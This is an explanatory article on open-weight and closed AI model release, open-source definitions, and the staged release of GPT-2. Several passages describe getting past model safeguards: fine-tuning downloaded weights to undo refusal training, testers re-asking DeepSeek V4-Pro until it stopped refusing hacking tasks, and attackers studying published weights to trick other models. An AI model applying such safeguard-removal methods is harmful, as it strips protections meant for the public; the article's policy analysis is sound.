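# Open-weight and closed release of AI models, and how release is governed

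## What is released when an AI model is released

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training. Releasing a model means letting people outside the developer's staff use it. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an app or a programming interface (API). Moonshot AI and Z.ai in China and Amazon in the United States have published the weights of strong models, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private. Anyone who has a model's weights can run and change it without asking permission.

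### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Before training the weights are random and the predictions worthless. The training program feeds in a passage, looks at the probability p that the model gave to the token that really came next, and computes an error, usually L = −log p. If p was 0.5 the error is 0.69; if p was 0.01 it is 4.6. The program then shifts every weight w slightly in the direction that makes the error smaller:

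w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small step size. After many repetitions, over trillions of tokens for a large model, the weights contain what the model has learned, but nobody can read them the way a programmer reads source code.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples, generally by the same rule as the original training. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant and to train the assistant to decline harmful requests. The rule requires only the weights and some examples, so anyone who has downloaded a model can also fine-tune it, for example to add a hospital's vocabulary or to undo the refusals.

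Running a finished model, with its weights fixed, is called inference, and it can require a lot of hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion of them at a time, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. At one byte each, the weights would fill about 2.8 terabytes. Although anyone can download a model this large, not everyone has the hardware to run it.

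### The parts of a release

Weights are one part of what a developer has at the end of a project. In the OECD's *AI openness*, an article on a primer that the intergovernmental organisation produced for policymakers, the parts fall into three layers:

- Code: the training code that produced the weights, the evaluation code that tested them, and the inference code that runs them.
- Documentation: evaluation results, and "cards" that describe the model and its data.
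- Data: the training data, the evaluation data, and the weights themselves.

A developer can publish or withhold each part separately. The weights and inference code are enough to run the model. The training data lets outsiders check what the model learned from, including whether it contained test questions or private records. With the training code as well, a group with enough money could repeat the training and see whether it gets a similar model. Many developers publish the weights, inference code and some documentation but withhold the training data. Outsiders can then use and alter the model but cannot retrace how it was made, and people disagree about whether such a release should be called "open".

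### From internal use to full publication

Five forms of release cover most cases, though releases often mix them. The forms differ in who can run, inspect, change and withdraw the model.

| Form of release | Who can run it | Who can inspect the weights | Who can change it | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff | The developer | The developer | The developer |
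| Hosted access | Anyone with an account, or only approved customers | The developer | The developer; customers may fine-tune a version if the developer sells that service | The developer |
| Gated download | Approved applicants, on their own machines | Approved applicants | Approved applicants | Nobody completely; the developer can stop new downloads and enforce a contract |
| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware | Anyone | Anyone | Nobody |
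| Full publication | Anyone with the hardware | Anyone, along with the data and code behind them | Anyone, including by training again from the start | Nobody |

Hosted access ranges from models open to the general public to models limited to approved users. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, to approved security customers. OpenAI sells other models to the general public. Gated access means that only people approved by the developer or a government can use or download a model.

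Open weights also allow hosting companies to run a model on their own servers and sell access to it. Most people who use a very large open-weight model have to go through one of these companies. Day to day, they are in much the same position as a closed model's customers, except that they can switch to another host and keep using the same model.

### Why publication cannot be undone

A developer that hosts a model can cut off every user at once by switching it off. If users have downloaded the model, the developer can delete the original file, but the copies still work and their owners can pass them on. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 4 September 2026, and Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open-weight models, counted about 410,000 downloads in roughly its first month. This count includes repeat downloads by the same machines, so there are fewer separate holders than downloads, but still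 far more than anyone could trace.

A developer can easily move from closed to open release. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API on 23 October 2026 and put the weights on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, on 4 November. If it had found something alarming in those twelve days, it could have withheld the weights. A developer unsure of a model's dangers therefore has a reason to start closed, because weights can't be recalled once they are published.

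In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, counts permanence among the benefits of open weights, because a business or laboratory can build on downloaded weights that no provider can alter or discontinue. The same analysis calls the risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" for models with dangerous capabilities.

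### Safeguards in the model and around it

Developers train some safeguards against misuse into a model's weights. The host runs others, called system-level safeguards, separately from the weights. It monitors what users ask, uses classifiers (separate programs that flag or block harmful requests and answers), and bans abusive accounts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, with closed American models. The closed models' system-level safeguards, which are on in the versions the public gets, were switched off to measure the most those models could do.

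Downloading the weights does not include the safeguards that operate outside the model. A hosting company can set up its own, and Moonshot can police its own service, but neither can impose safeguards on someone who runs the weights privately.

Safeguards in the weights remain after a model is downloaded, but users may later remove them. The most common is refusal training, which is fine-tuning on examples of declined requests. AISI says it is often easy to reverse for someone who has the weights. AISI seldom needed to reverse it in its own tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task, mostly in reverse engineering, and the testers got past these refusals by asking again a few times.

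A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot cut hacking data from K3.1 Pro's training before releasing the weights. This protection relies less on refusals, which an attacker can strip away, because the attacker also has to supply the missing skill. According to Moonshot's figures, which Metro Libre relays, the released model solved 81% of the problems in a cybersecurity test called xdev-bench-hard, against 90.5% for a version without the restrictions. If those numbers are right, the restrictions lowered the model's success on that test by about a tenth.

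### What people hope for and fear from open weights

Supporters of open weights argue first that independent experts can examine the model itself for biases and vulnerabilities, whereas customers of a closed model see only its answers. Some safety research is impossible without the weights, including, according to AISI, part of the work of its own Model Transparency team. A more everyday benefit is privacy, since a hospital that runs a model on its own machines sends no patient data to a supplier. The hospital also avoids depending on that supplier, if it can afford the very powerful hardware that a model of this size requires, as news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* points out.

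Open weights also help competition. A start-up can build on a published model for much less than it would cost to train one, and several hosts can compete to sell the same model. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, one long run of its simulated network attack costs about $85 with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5 for about half the price, while DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than either.

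Releasing a model's weights also carries risks. A person who runs a model privately can remove its refusals and misuse it unobserved. Flaws also last longer, because the developer can only publish a better version and hope that people switch, whereas the developer of a closed model can fix a flaw for all users in one update. The OECD article adds that a model may have memorised private or copyrighted material, which then spreads with every copy, and that attackers can study one model's published weights to learn how to trick other models.

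The same model can serve both attackers and defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic, Papadatos, who finds this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The two claims are compatible, because Hugging Face employs people who can deploy a new model during an emergency and most organisations that criminals attack do not.

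How much these dangers count against a release depends on its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Marginal risk depends partly on the gap between the best open-weight model and the best closed one. Researchers usually express this gap in time, by taking an open model's score and finding how long ago a closed model first reached it.

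Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compares open-weight and closed models using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. It found that the best open-weight models since January 2026 had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The uncertainty is considerable, as the error ranges overlap for Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 in April 2026, and GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4 three days later. Epoch published the finding on 29 May, before Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro existed, and the list of findings in its *Open-weight models* had no newer general figure in late November. In October 2025 Epoch had estimated the lag at about three months, so by this measure the gap had widened slightly.

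In a later calculation, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*) used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to compare open-weight and closed models. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337. Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 now stood at 368. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. These gaps depend on the date of the comparison, since Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights were released and fell another day behind each day after that.

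In hacking, by contrast, AISI reported in July 2026 that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks with five attempts each, on which the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February. The 7-month figure comes from attacks on simulated networks, chiefly a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in these as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025. AISI gives this comparison less weight because it has few such networks. It also warned that the narrower gap did not show whether open-weight models would match the much larger jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April.

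The first results after that warning were mixed. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. In October, Epoch AI placed GLM-5.3, then the top open-weight model on its cyber index, 6 to 7 months behind the frontier. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so comparing their figures does not show whether the gap in hacking ability has grown again since July.

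General indices may overstate how close open models are to closed ones. According to *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. Adjusted by that factor, Epoch's estimate of four months would be closer to eight. The post also describes a bias in the other direction, since testers often run open models through outside hosts, which may serve them in a degraded form. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, objects to using a single number because it hides which abilities open models have and which they lack. These estimates also date closed models from when people outside the developer could test them, though developers may have had equally good models in private for some time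 before.

Defenders with access to the best closed models can use the lag to repair their systems before attackers can download a similar model. Evidence from 2026 suggests they have roughly three to eight months.

### Convergence and oversight

Moonshot sold access to its model before publishing the weights, and removed some of the hacking data. OpenAI, which keeps its strongest models closed, now denies some paying customers access to its best security model. Are open and closed developers converging on staged releases, audits or licences?

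In a staged release, the developer releases a model in steps, to wider groups of people or in stronger versions, and checks something between steps. A delay alone does not make a release staged. An audited release depends on, or is followed by, an examination by someone other than the developer. "Licensed release" has two meanings. It can refer to licence conditions, which are terms in a copyright licence or contract that limit what users may do. For example, a large company that wants to sell K3.1 Pro as a service must first sign an agreement with Moonshot. The term can also refer to government authorisation, which is a state's permission to release a model or to serve a particular customer.

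The other question is whether releasing weights improves oversight. An auditor with black-box access can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the model's weights and internal activity, and fine-tune it. In principle, open weights give everyone white-box access. It is less clear whether outsiders use that access to find faults that black-box tests miss, and whether anyone with the power to correct a developer acts on what they find.

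## The Open Source AI Definition and the dispute over what "open" means

People call models "open" or "open source" when the developers have published anything from the weights alone to every file used to build them. For software, "open source" has had an accepted meaning since the late 1990s, maintained by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that approves software licences. In October 2024 OSI published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, which extends the idea to models. The label has legal value as well as prestige because the EU's AI Act exempts some open-source models from certain duties, though the Act uses its own test to decide which models qualify.

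### What the definition requires

OSI starts from four freedoms that it took over from free software. Anyone must be free to:

- use the system for any purpose, without asking permission
- study how it works and inspect its components
- modify it for any purpose, including to change its output
- share it, with or without modifications

A licence can grant all four and still be of little use to someone who lacks the right files. OSI's older definition therefore requires software developers to publish source code, in the form in which a programmer would prefer to change it. For machine learning, the new definition replaces source code with three things:

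- **Parameters:** the weights and other settings, under terms that OSI approves.
- **Code:** everything the developer used to filter the data, train the model and run it, under an OSI-approved licence.
- **Data information:** enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

The data information must cover where all the training data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, including any data that the developer cannot share. The developer must also list which training data is publicly available or for sale, and where to get it.

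OSI's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* sorts training data by what the law permits. Developers must share open data, which anyone may copy and pass on. They must explain where to get data that is merely visible online or for sale. They must describe data that can't be shared, such as medical records, in enough detail that a hospital, for example, could build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients.

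These answers are stricter than the definition itself, which requires descriptions and lists but does not explicitly require developers to release data they could lawfully publish. Some readers have interpreted the definition as even stricter than the answers. *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, from the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, describes OSI as requiring the data to be public.

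The freedom to use a system for any purpose also rules out licence conditions against misuse. A system does not meet the definition if its developer publishes everything but forbids military use. OSI treats responsible development as a separate matter, for governments and others to settle.

### Why a model has no source code

Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler turns it into the binary file that a computer runs. People read the source to find out why a program behaves as it does and edit it to change that behaviour. Compiling the edited source usually costs almost nothing.

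Editing a model and understanding it require different materials. People usually edit a model by fine-tuning its weights, which they cannot read. To find out why the model behaves as it does, they often need the training data and the code that processed it. For example, if a model repeats a false claim about a medicine, its users can fine-tune it on corrected answers without seeing its training data. But they need the data to find out whether the claim came from one website or thousands, and what else the model learned from those sources.

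Retraining a model also differs from recompiling software. OSI points out that even a model's own developer struggles to repeat a training run reliably, so the definition requires only a "substantially equivalent" system. It includes no test for equivalence. OSI never required software developers to publish their compilers, but it does require the training code because, unlike compilers, training code is not standardised.

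### The dispute over training data

The definition was criticized immediately. FOSS Force (2025), a news site on free software, lists three main objections: that the definition does not require open training data, that "open source" cannot apply to AI at all, and that stretching the term would make it meaningless. Two prominent critics, Amanda Brock and Bruce Perens, remained unconvinced a year later. Perens wrote the original definition of open-source software.

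In the OSI forum thread *A Journey toward defining Open Source AI*, one participant argued that the definition has to require data, because OSI accepts that data is essential for studying a system and study is one of the four freedoms. The participant also rejected the idea that people modify only the weights. Developers filter, de-duplicate and rebalance their data before training, which the participant considered equivalent to editing source code before compiling it.

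OSI replies that volunteers who analysed existing systems during the drafting found that modifying a model depends more on the training and data-processing code than on the data. Both sides have a point, because they are considering different users. Someone adapting a finished model usually needs only its weights, while a developer preparing the next version uses the training data again.

OSI's other arguments are legal and practical. In its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025), it cites patients who consent to the use of their records for training but not to publication. EU copyright law lets developers train on some copyrighted works without letting them redistribute those works. National rules also differ. Italy, for example, claims rights over images of Michelangelo's *David* that other countries may not recognise. Any very large dataset will also contain some copyrighted material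 by accident, and under a rule requiring release of all the data, a model could lose its open-source status if one such work were found. OSI concludes that such a rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche.

Slides from OSI's *2025 affiliates town hall* (2025) give the Free Software Foundation's position that developers may have good moral reasons to withhold medical data. The foundation would still call the resulting system nonfree, though it accepts that using it could be ethically excusable. This weakens OSI's medical example, which supports building such systems more than calling them open source. OSI's argument about competition is stronger. If closed developers can train on data that open developers must avoid, open models start at a disadvantage. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, which supports free-software projects, expects a reasonable answer to take at least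 a decade.

Others find the definition too strict. According to the same slides, developers have made thousands of variants of Meta's Llama models without the original training code, and none of the leading commercial releases met the definition.

The trial results suggest that the allowance for private data had made little difference by 2024. OSI's volunteers passed five models or families: Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5. They failed Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral, and thought that BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably pass with different legal terms. None of the five that passed was among the strongest models in 2024. The big developers were withholding training code and detailed descriptions as well as data, so their models could not pass under a looser rule on data alone. OSI does not treat these results as certifications and does not review individual systems.

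### From one threshold to four labels

In 2025 Stefano Maffulli, then OSI's executive director, argued that a system either meets the threshold for open source or does not. By that autumn OSI was preparing recommendations to its board for an updated definition, according to the All Things Open conference session *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025).

OSI then helped the digital ministers of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, to write a document that describes openness as a spectrum. In the text, which the G7 (2026) ministers approved in Paris on 29 May, they proposed four labels:

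- **Weights Available AI:** free weights and the code to run them, under a licence that restricts use.
- **Open Weights AI:** the same parts under an open-source licence.
- **Open Source AI:** training code as well, and the full training data except where sharing is legally or technically impossible.
- **Open Source AI with Open Data:** all of these parts, with no exception for data.

The labels are not binding, but they narrow the gap that critics found in OSI's definition. A developer who can share data must now do so to earn the label "Open Source AI". OSI (2026) acknowledges that the ministers' rule is stricter than its own.

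RedMonk, a firm that studies software developers, read the G7 text as support for treating openness as a spectrum and judged that adoption of OSI's definition "has been minimal". OSI has since started a two-year fellowship with Duke University, and the fellowship's work includes exploring possible revisions to the definition (*Open Source AI Fellowship Announced at UN Open Source Week*). On 21 October 2026, OSI also held a meeting on the definition's effects, the *Open Source AI Salon* (2026). In November, its forum still had a thread on what should follow version 1.0.

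### The Model Openness Framework

The Linux Foundation, which hosts many large open-source projects, backs a system that sorts models into classes. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes completeness from openness, which people often confuse. Completeness is how many of a model's parts the developer publishes. Openness is whether each part has a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it for any purpose.

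The framework counts 17 components. In LF AI & Data's *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024), from the Linux Foundation's AI branch, they build up in three classes:

| Class | What the developer publishes | What users can do |
|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, test results, model card and data card | Run, fine-tune, build on and share the model |
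| II, Open Tooling | All of Class III, plus training, inference and evaluation code, evaluation data and supporting tools | Follow the training process and check benchmark claims |
| I, Open Science | All of Class II, plus a research paper, training data, data-processing code and weights saved during training | Audit the whole process and build a similar model |

A release doesn't qualify for a class if any part that the class requires has a restrictive licence. BLOOM, a multilingual model from a large research collaboration, came with extensive documentation, but White and colleagues count it as "source-available" because its licence restricts use. Training data is an exception, because developers must provide it for Class I but can do so under any licence or none. They can also link to data already online if they provide the processing code.

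OSI's checklist takes most of its code requirements from Class II and adds the data-processing code from Class I, but leaves the evaluation code and data optional. A model trained on private patient records could therefore meet OSI's definition without qualifying for Class I. One commenter on *Draft v.0.0.9 of the Open Source AI Definition is available for comments* thought only Class I should count as open source and called Class II "Toxic Candy".

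Developers classify their own models with a free online tool, and the framework relies on other people to dispute false claims, so its badges are closer to a declaration than to an audit.

### Four releases under both tests

Meta has long described Llama as open source, and its licence is the best-known reason for rejecting that label. Under the terms for Llama 4, released in April 2025, a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users at the time of release must ask Meta for permission, which Meta can refuse. Anyone who uses Llama to train another model and distributes that model must put "Llama" at the start of its name. Meta also bans a list of uses, including military ones, and withholds the licence's rights from people and companies based in the EU, though they may use products that others have built with the model. Moonshot also attaches a commercial condition to its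 Kimi models.

The 700-million clause affects very few companies, but it still conflicts with the freedom to use a system without asking permission. The ban on certain uses conflicts with the freedom to use a system for any purpose.

The table compares Llama 4 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (August 2025), DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) and Olmo 3 (November 2025). Olmo 3, developed by Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, is the successor to the OLMo model that OSI's volunteers found to meet the definition. Apache 2.0 and MIT are standard open-source licences.

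| | Llama 4 | gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek-R1 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Yes, with restrictions | Yes, Apache 2.0 | Yes, MIT | Yes, Apache 2.0 |
| Code to run the model | Yes, with restrictions | Yes, Apache 2.0 | Yes, MIT | Yes, Apache 2.0 |
| Full training code | No | No | No | Yes |
| Training data | No; broad description | No; broad description | No; partial description | Yes |
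| Weights saved during training | No | No | No | Yes |
| Documentation | Model card | Model card with detailed tests | Technical report | Technical report, model cards and data cards |
| OSI's definition | Fails on licence, code and data information | Fails on code and data information | Fails on code and data information | Probably meets it |
| Model Openness Framework | No class | Class III at most | Class III at most | Probably Class I |
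| G7 label | Weights Available | Open Weights | Open Weights | Open Source AI with Open Data |

The bottom three rows apply the published tests to the developers' own documents and are not official rulings. Class III is uncertain for gpt-oss and DeepSeek-R1 because neither has a proper data card. The specification also requires the final "optimizer state", the running values that a training program keeps for each weight and needs to resume where it stopped. Few developers publish it, so a strict reader would not assign either model a class.

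OpenAI and DeepSeek have released model weights under open-source licences. The models still don't meet OSI's definition of open-source AI, because outsiders lack the training code and a description of the training data. In 2025, OSI did credit DeepSeek with releasing more of its training code and infrastructure over time.

### Openwashing and the power of the large developers

Critics call it openwashing when a company presents a mostly closed model as open source. White and colleagues also attribute mislabelling to confusion over licences. Developers often apply software licences, which cover code, to model weights, which White and colleagues regard as data. Some people fine-tune a model that has a restrictive licence and republish it under a permissive one without the right to do so. About 65% of models and 72% of datasets on Hugging Face had no licence, according to a count that White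 and colleagues cite. *MOT* (Le Hors, 2026), a presentation on the framework's online tool, still listed improperly converted licences and missing datasets among the field's problems.

Meta replied in 2024 that no single definition of open-source AI exists and that older definitions do not fit today's models. This is a reasonable answer on training data, which OSI's own supporters disagree about. It does not answer the objection to the licence, because a program that large companies may use only with permission would not meet the definition of open-source software either.

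David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made a broader criticism in the journal *Nature* in 2024. They accept that open models can bring transparency and let people reuse and extend others' work, but argue that this does little to spread power over the industry. Building a large model takes computing capacity, data, human labour and programming frameworks. A few companies control much of this, and they keep control of their data centres when they publish a model's weights. Meta created PyTorch, a popular framework for building models, and Google created its rival TensorFlow. When outsiders build on a company's free tools and models, this work trains future employees for the company and produces improvements that it can take back into its own products.

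Figures on use partly support this argument. In *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), OSI cites a Mozilla report in which open models account for 20% of usage, measured in tokens, but only 4% of revenue. Running them became six to fifty times cheaper in three years. Customers therefore get a lot of use for little money, which gives them more bargaining power. But about 200 models, or 0.01% of those on Hugging Face, account for nearly half of all downloads. People who build on these models inherit the choices of a small number of developers, and few could afford to train a replacement. OSI points to governments that have begun to address the shortage of computing power by funding it for open projects.

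James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), reaches a similar view based on what researchers need. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (August 2026), he calls open weights progress but says that without the data and training code they amount to "open distribution". He says researchers cannot study how the training data shaped a model's cultural assumptions, or properly audit how it represents different populations. He adds that they cannot test new architectures at the scale where new behaviour appears. He wants universities to build leading systems because they can work on longer timescales than companies and publish results for others to check.

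Landay is right that researchers need the training data to study its effects. But he goes too far when he says that researchers with only the weights can only observe a finished system from outside, since they can examine its internal activity and retrain it. Testing architectures at full scale takes computing capacity that even a complete release doesn't provide, as Widder, Whittaker and West argue.

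Stanford HAI names Class I of the Model Openness Framework as its standard, but would accept "a thoroughly documented, auditable account" of the training data instead of the data itself. Its standard for training data is therefore closer to OSI's definition than to Class I.

### What each part lets outsiders check

The parts of a release support different kinds of oversight:

| Part | What outsiders can check with it | What they still cannot establish |
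|---|---|---|
| Weights | How the model behaves without the host's filters, what happens inside it, and how it changes under fine-tuning | Which training examples caused a behaviour |
| Inference and evaluation code, with the test data | Whether the developer's benchmark scores hold up | Whether the model saw the test questions in training |
| Training code | What the developer rewarded, in what order it trained the model, and whether the method contains errors | What the model learned from |
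| Training data | Whether it contains test questions, private records, copyrighted text or planted examples, and whom it leaves out | How much a given example affected the model, without further experiments |
| Weights saved during training | When an ability or a fault first appeared | Its cause, without the data from that stage |
| Documentation | Whether the developer's account is consistent and agrees with outside tests | Whether the account is complete |

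A group with all of these and enough computing capacity can also remove part of the data, retrain the model and compare the results. This is the most direct way to test whether that data caused a fault, and the most expensive for a large model.

OSI requires at least a description of the training data, which supports weaker checks than the data itself. A company building on a model can use the description to assess the risk of bias, breaches of privacy law or copyright claims, and OSI cited such checks in 2025 as a reason for requiring it. But the company has to trust that the developer left nothing out. If the model reproduces a long passage from a book that the description doesn't mention, the company has good reason to doubt the description, but it would need the data to find out what else is missing.

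## GPT-2 and LLaMA, the first staged and gated releases

When OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 in February 2019, AI researchers normally published a model's weights along with the paper describing it. OpenAI at first published only the smallest of four versions, then released the others over the next nine months. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models only to people it had approved. The weights leaked about a week later.

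### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. According to ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019), the model could write coherent paragraphs and do some translation and summarising without being trained for those tasks. The largest version had 1.5 billion weights, less than a thousandth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

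OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abusive posts. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's final report on the release, gives two reasons for releasing a small version first. Larger versions wrote more reliably, so tests of a small one could inform the decision about releasing the next. The delay would also give researchers time to prepare defences and the public time to become more sceptical of what it read.

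| Date in 2019 | Weights published | What else OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The research paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions, part of the training data and a simple detector of GPT-2's text |
| August | 774 million | A first report and a model contract for sharing weights with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | The final report and a stronger detector |

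The report describes staging as the plan from the start, but according to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI at first withheld the full model and changed its position to a "staged release" only in May.

### What the partners studied

OpenAI signed agreements with four research groups to let them study the larger versions of GPT-2 before their public release. Some groups received the weights, and others received an interface for generating text. The contract limited each partner to approved uses and required a progress report every four weeks. Partners also had to submit papers to OpenAI 30 days before sending them to a publisher, and OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

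Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University tested whether people believed news stories written by GPT-2. They had it continue a real *New York Times* article and showed readers the most readable results. About 66% found the stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible, compared with about 75% for the two larger versions, which scored about as well as real articles. They then repeated the study without selecting the best texts by hand, because a spammer producing thousands of messages would not do that. The three versions, from smallest to largest, scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 on a ten-point credibility scale. Readers often noticed errors but explained them away.

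OpenAI cited the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to publish the largest version. This is an early case of reasoning from marginal risk, because the 774-million-parameter version was already public. But if a developer compares each version only with the one before, every step can look small while the total increase in risk is large.

The Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writings. Each of the four resulting models produced propaganda fairly consistent with its ideology. The centre had therefore shown, before OpenAI published the full model, that this kind of misuse was possible.

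A group at the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect GPT-2's text after the model was fine-tuned, and a group at the University of Oregon developed tests for bias. In its own bias tests, OpenAI found that GPT-2 tended to describe criminals as men. It saw no significant difference in gender, racial or religious bias between the two largest versions.

OpenAI's best detector was right about 95% of the time on text from the largest version. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a working system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99%, because most text online came from people. If 10,000 of a million posts were machine-written and a detector judged 95% of each kind correctly, it would flag 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also 49,500 of the 990,000 written by people. Fine-tuning also made detection harder. After OpenAI trained GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews,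 the accuracy of a simpler detector fell to 76%.

### What OpenAI found about misuse

OpenAI also watched public websites and forums, including some where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but most lacked the skill, and these discussions had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the early interest to press coverage. By November they had seen discussion of spam and phishing but nobody writing code for it. They concluded that the threat from less skilled attackers was less immediate than they had thought.

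They could not rule out misuse by states or sophisticated criminals, who do not plan in public forums. The lack of visible misuse also does not show that staging prevented it. The full model was unavailable for most of the period, and even with it, producing convincing messages at scale took a lot of human supervision. The model may have been too weak to be worth misusing. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as such models grew more reliable.

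### The objections

Some researchers dismissed the decision to withhold GPT-2 as a publicity stunt. When the full version came out, The Next Web mocked the original warning with the headline *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). OpenAI's findings support the critics' view that the model posed little immediate danger. But OpenAI had said in February that it was unsure how to assess the risk, and nobody could have checked for misuse before the release.

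A second objection was that others could build the same model. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. One was a pair of researchers at Brown University, who published a similar model partly to show that it could be done. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his own version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. The delay therefore also depended on the restraint of people OpenAI had no authority over. By November others had released larger language models, so holding back the final version could have prevented very little. OpenAI said it kept to its schedule to give the field a complete test case of staged release.

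Withholding the model also hindered research. Rowan Zellers and colleagues, who built the fake-news generator Grover, argued that publishing such models helps defenders, because Grover was good at recognising its own text. OpenAI's results partly contradict this. Its best detector was built on RoBERTa, a model that does not generate text, and outperformed one built on a GPT-2 of the same size. Researchers could also train detectors on the sample texts OpenAI published in May. But they needed the weights to study how fine-tuning changes a model, and only the partners could get the weights of unreleased versions. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that private sharing could put researchers with little computing power at a disadvantage.

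### What staging could test

The four sizes of GPT-2 let OpenAI measure how credibility, bias and ease of detection changed as the model grew. None of the four could plan a cyberattack, for example, so OpenAI could not test for dangers of that kind, and the release offers little evidence about how long to hold back a model that poses them. OpenAI did not say in advance what result would stop the release. In August it said only that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version might change its plan.

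GPT-2's nine-month staged release was useful because OpenAI and its partner institutions ran experiments during it. A developer that waits without testing learns only whether someone else publishes a similar model first. Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3 in 2026, and whether that delay was useful also depends on what happened between the stages.

The partners who studied GPT-2 early were poorly placed to act as independent auditors, because OpenAI had chosen them and could review their papers. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, proposed auditing models during a staged release and having a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access. Researchers would then have less reason to fear losing access over unflattering results.

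### Structured access and the gradient of release

OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, private and let people use the model through an API. Shevlane (2022) named this approach and set out a theory of it in *Structured Access*. Under structured access, people can use an AI system without receiving a copy of it. The developer has to restrict how people use the system and stop them from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Shevlane argued that cloud services suit this best because software on a user's own computer is much harder to protect.

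Unlike GPT-2's staged release, structured access lets a developer withdraw a model after releasing it. But users then depend on the developer's permission, including researchers whose work might embarrass the developer.

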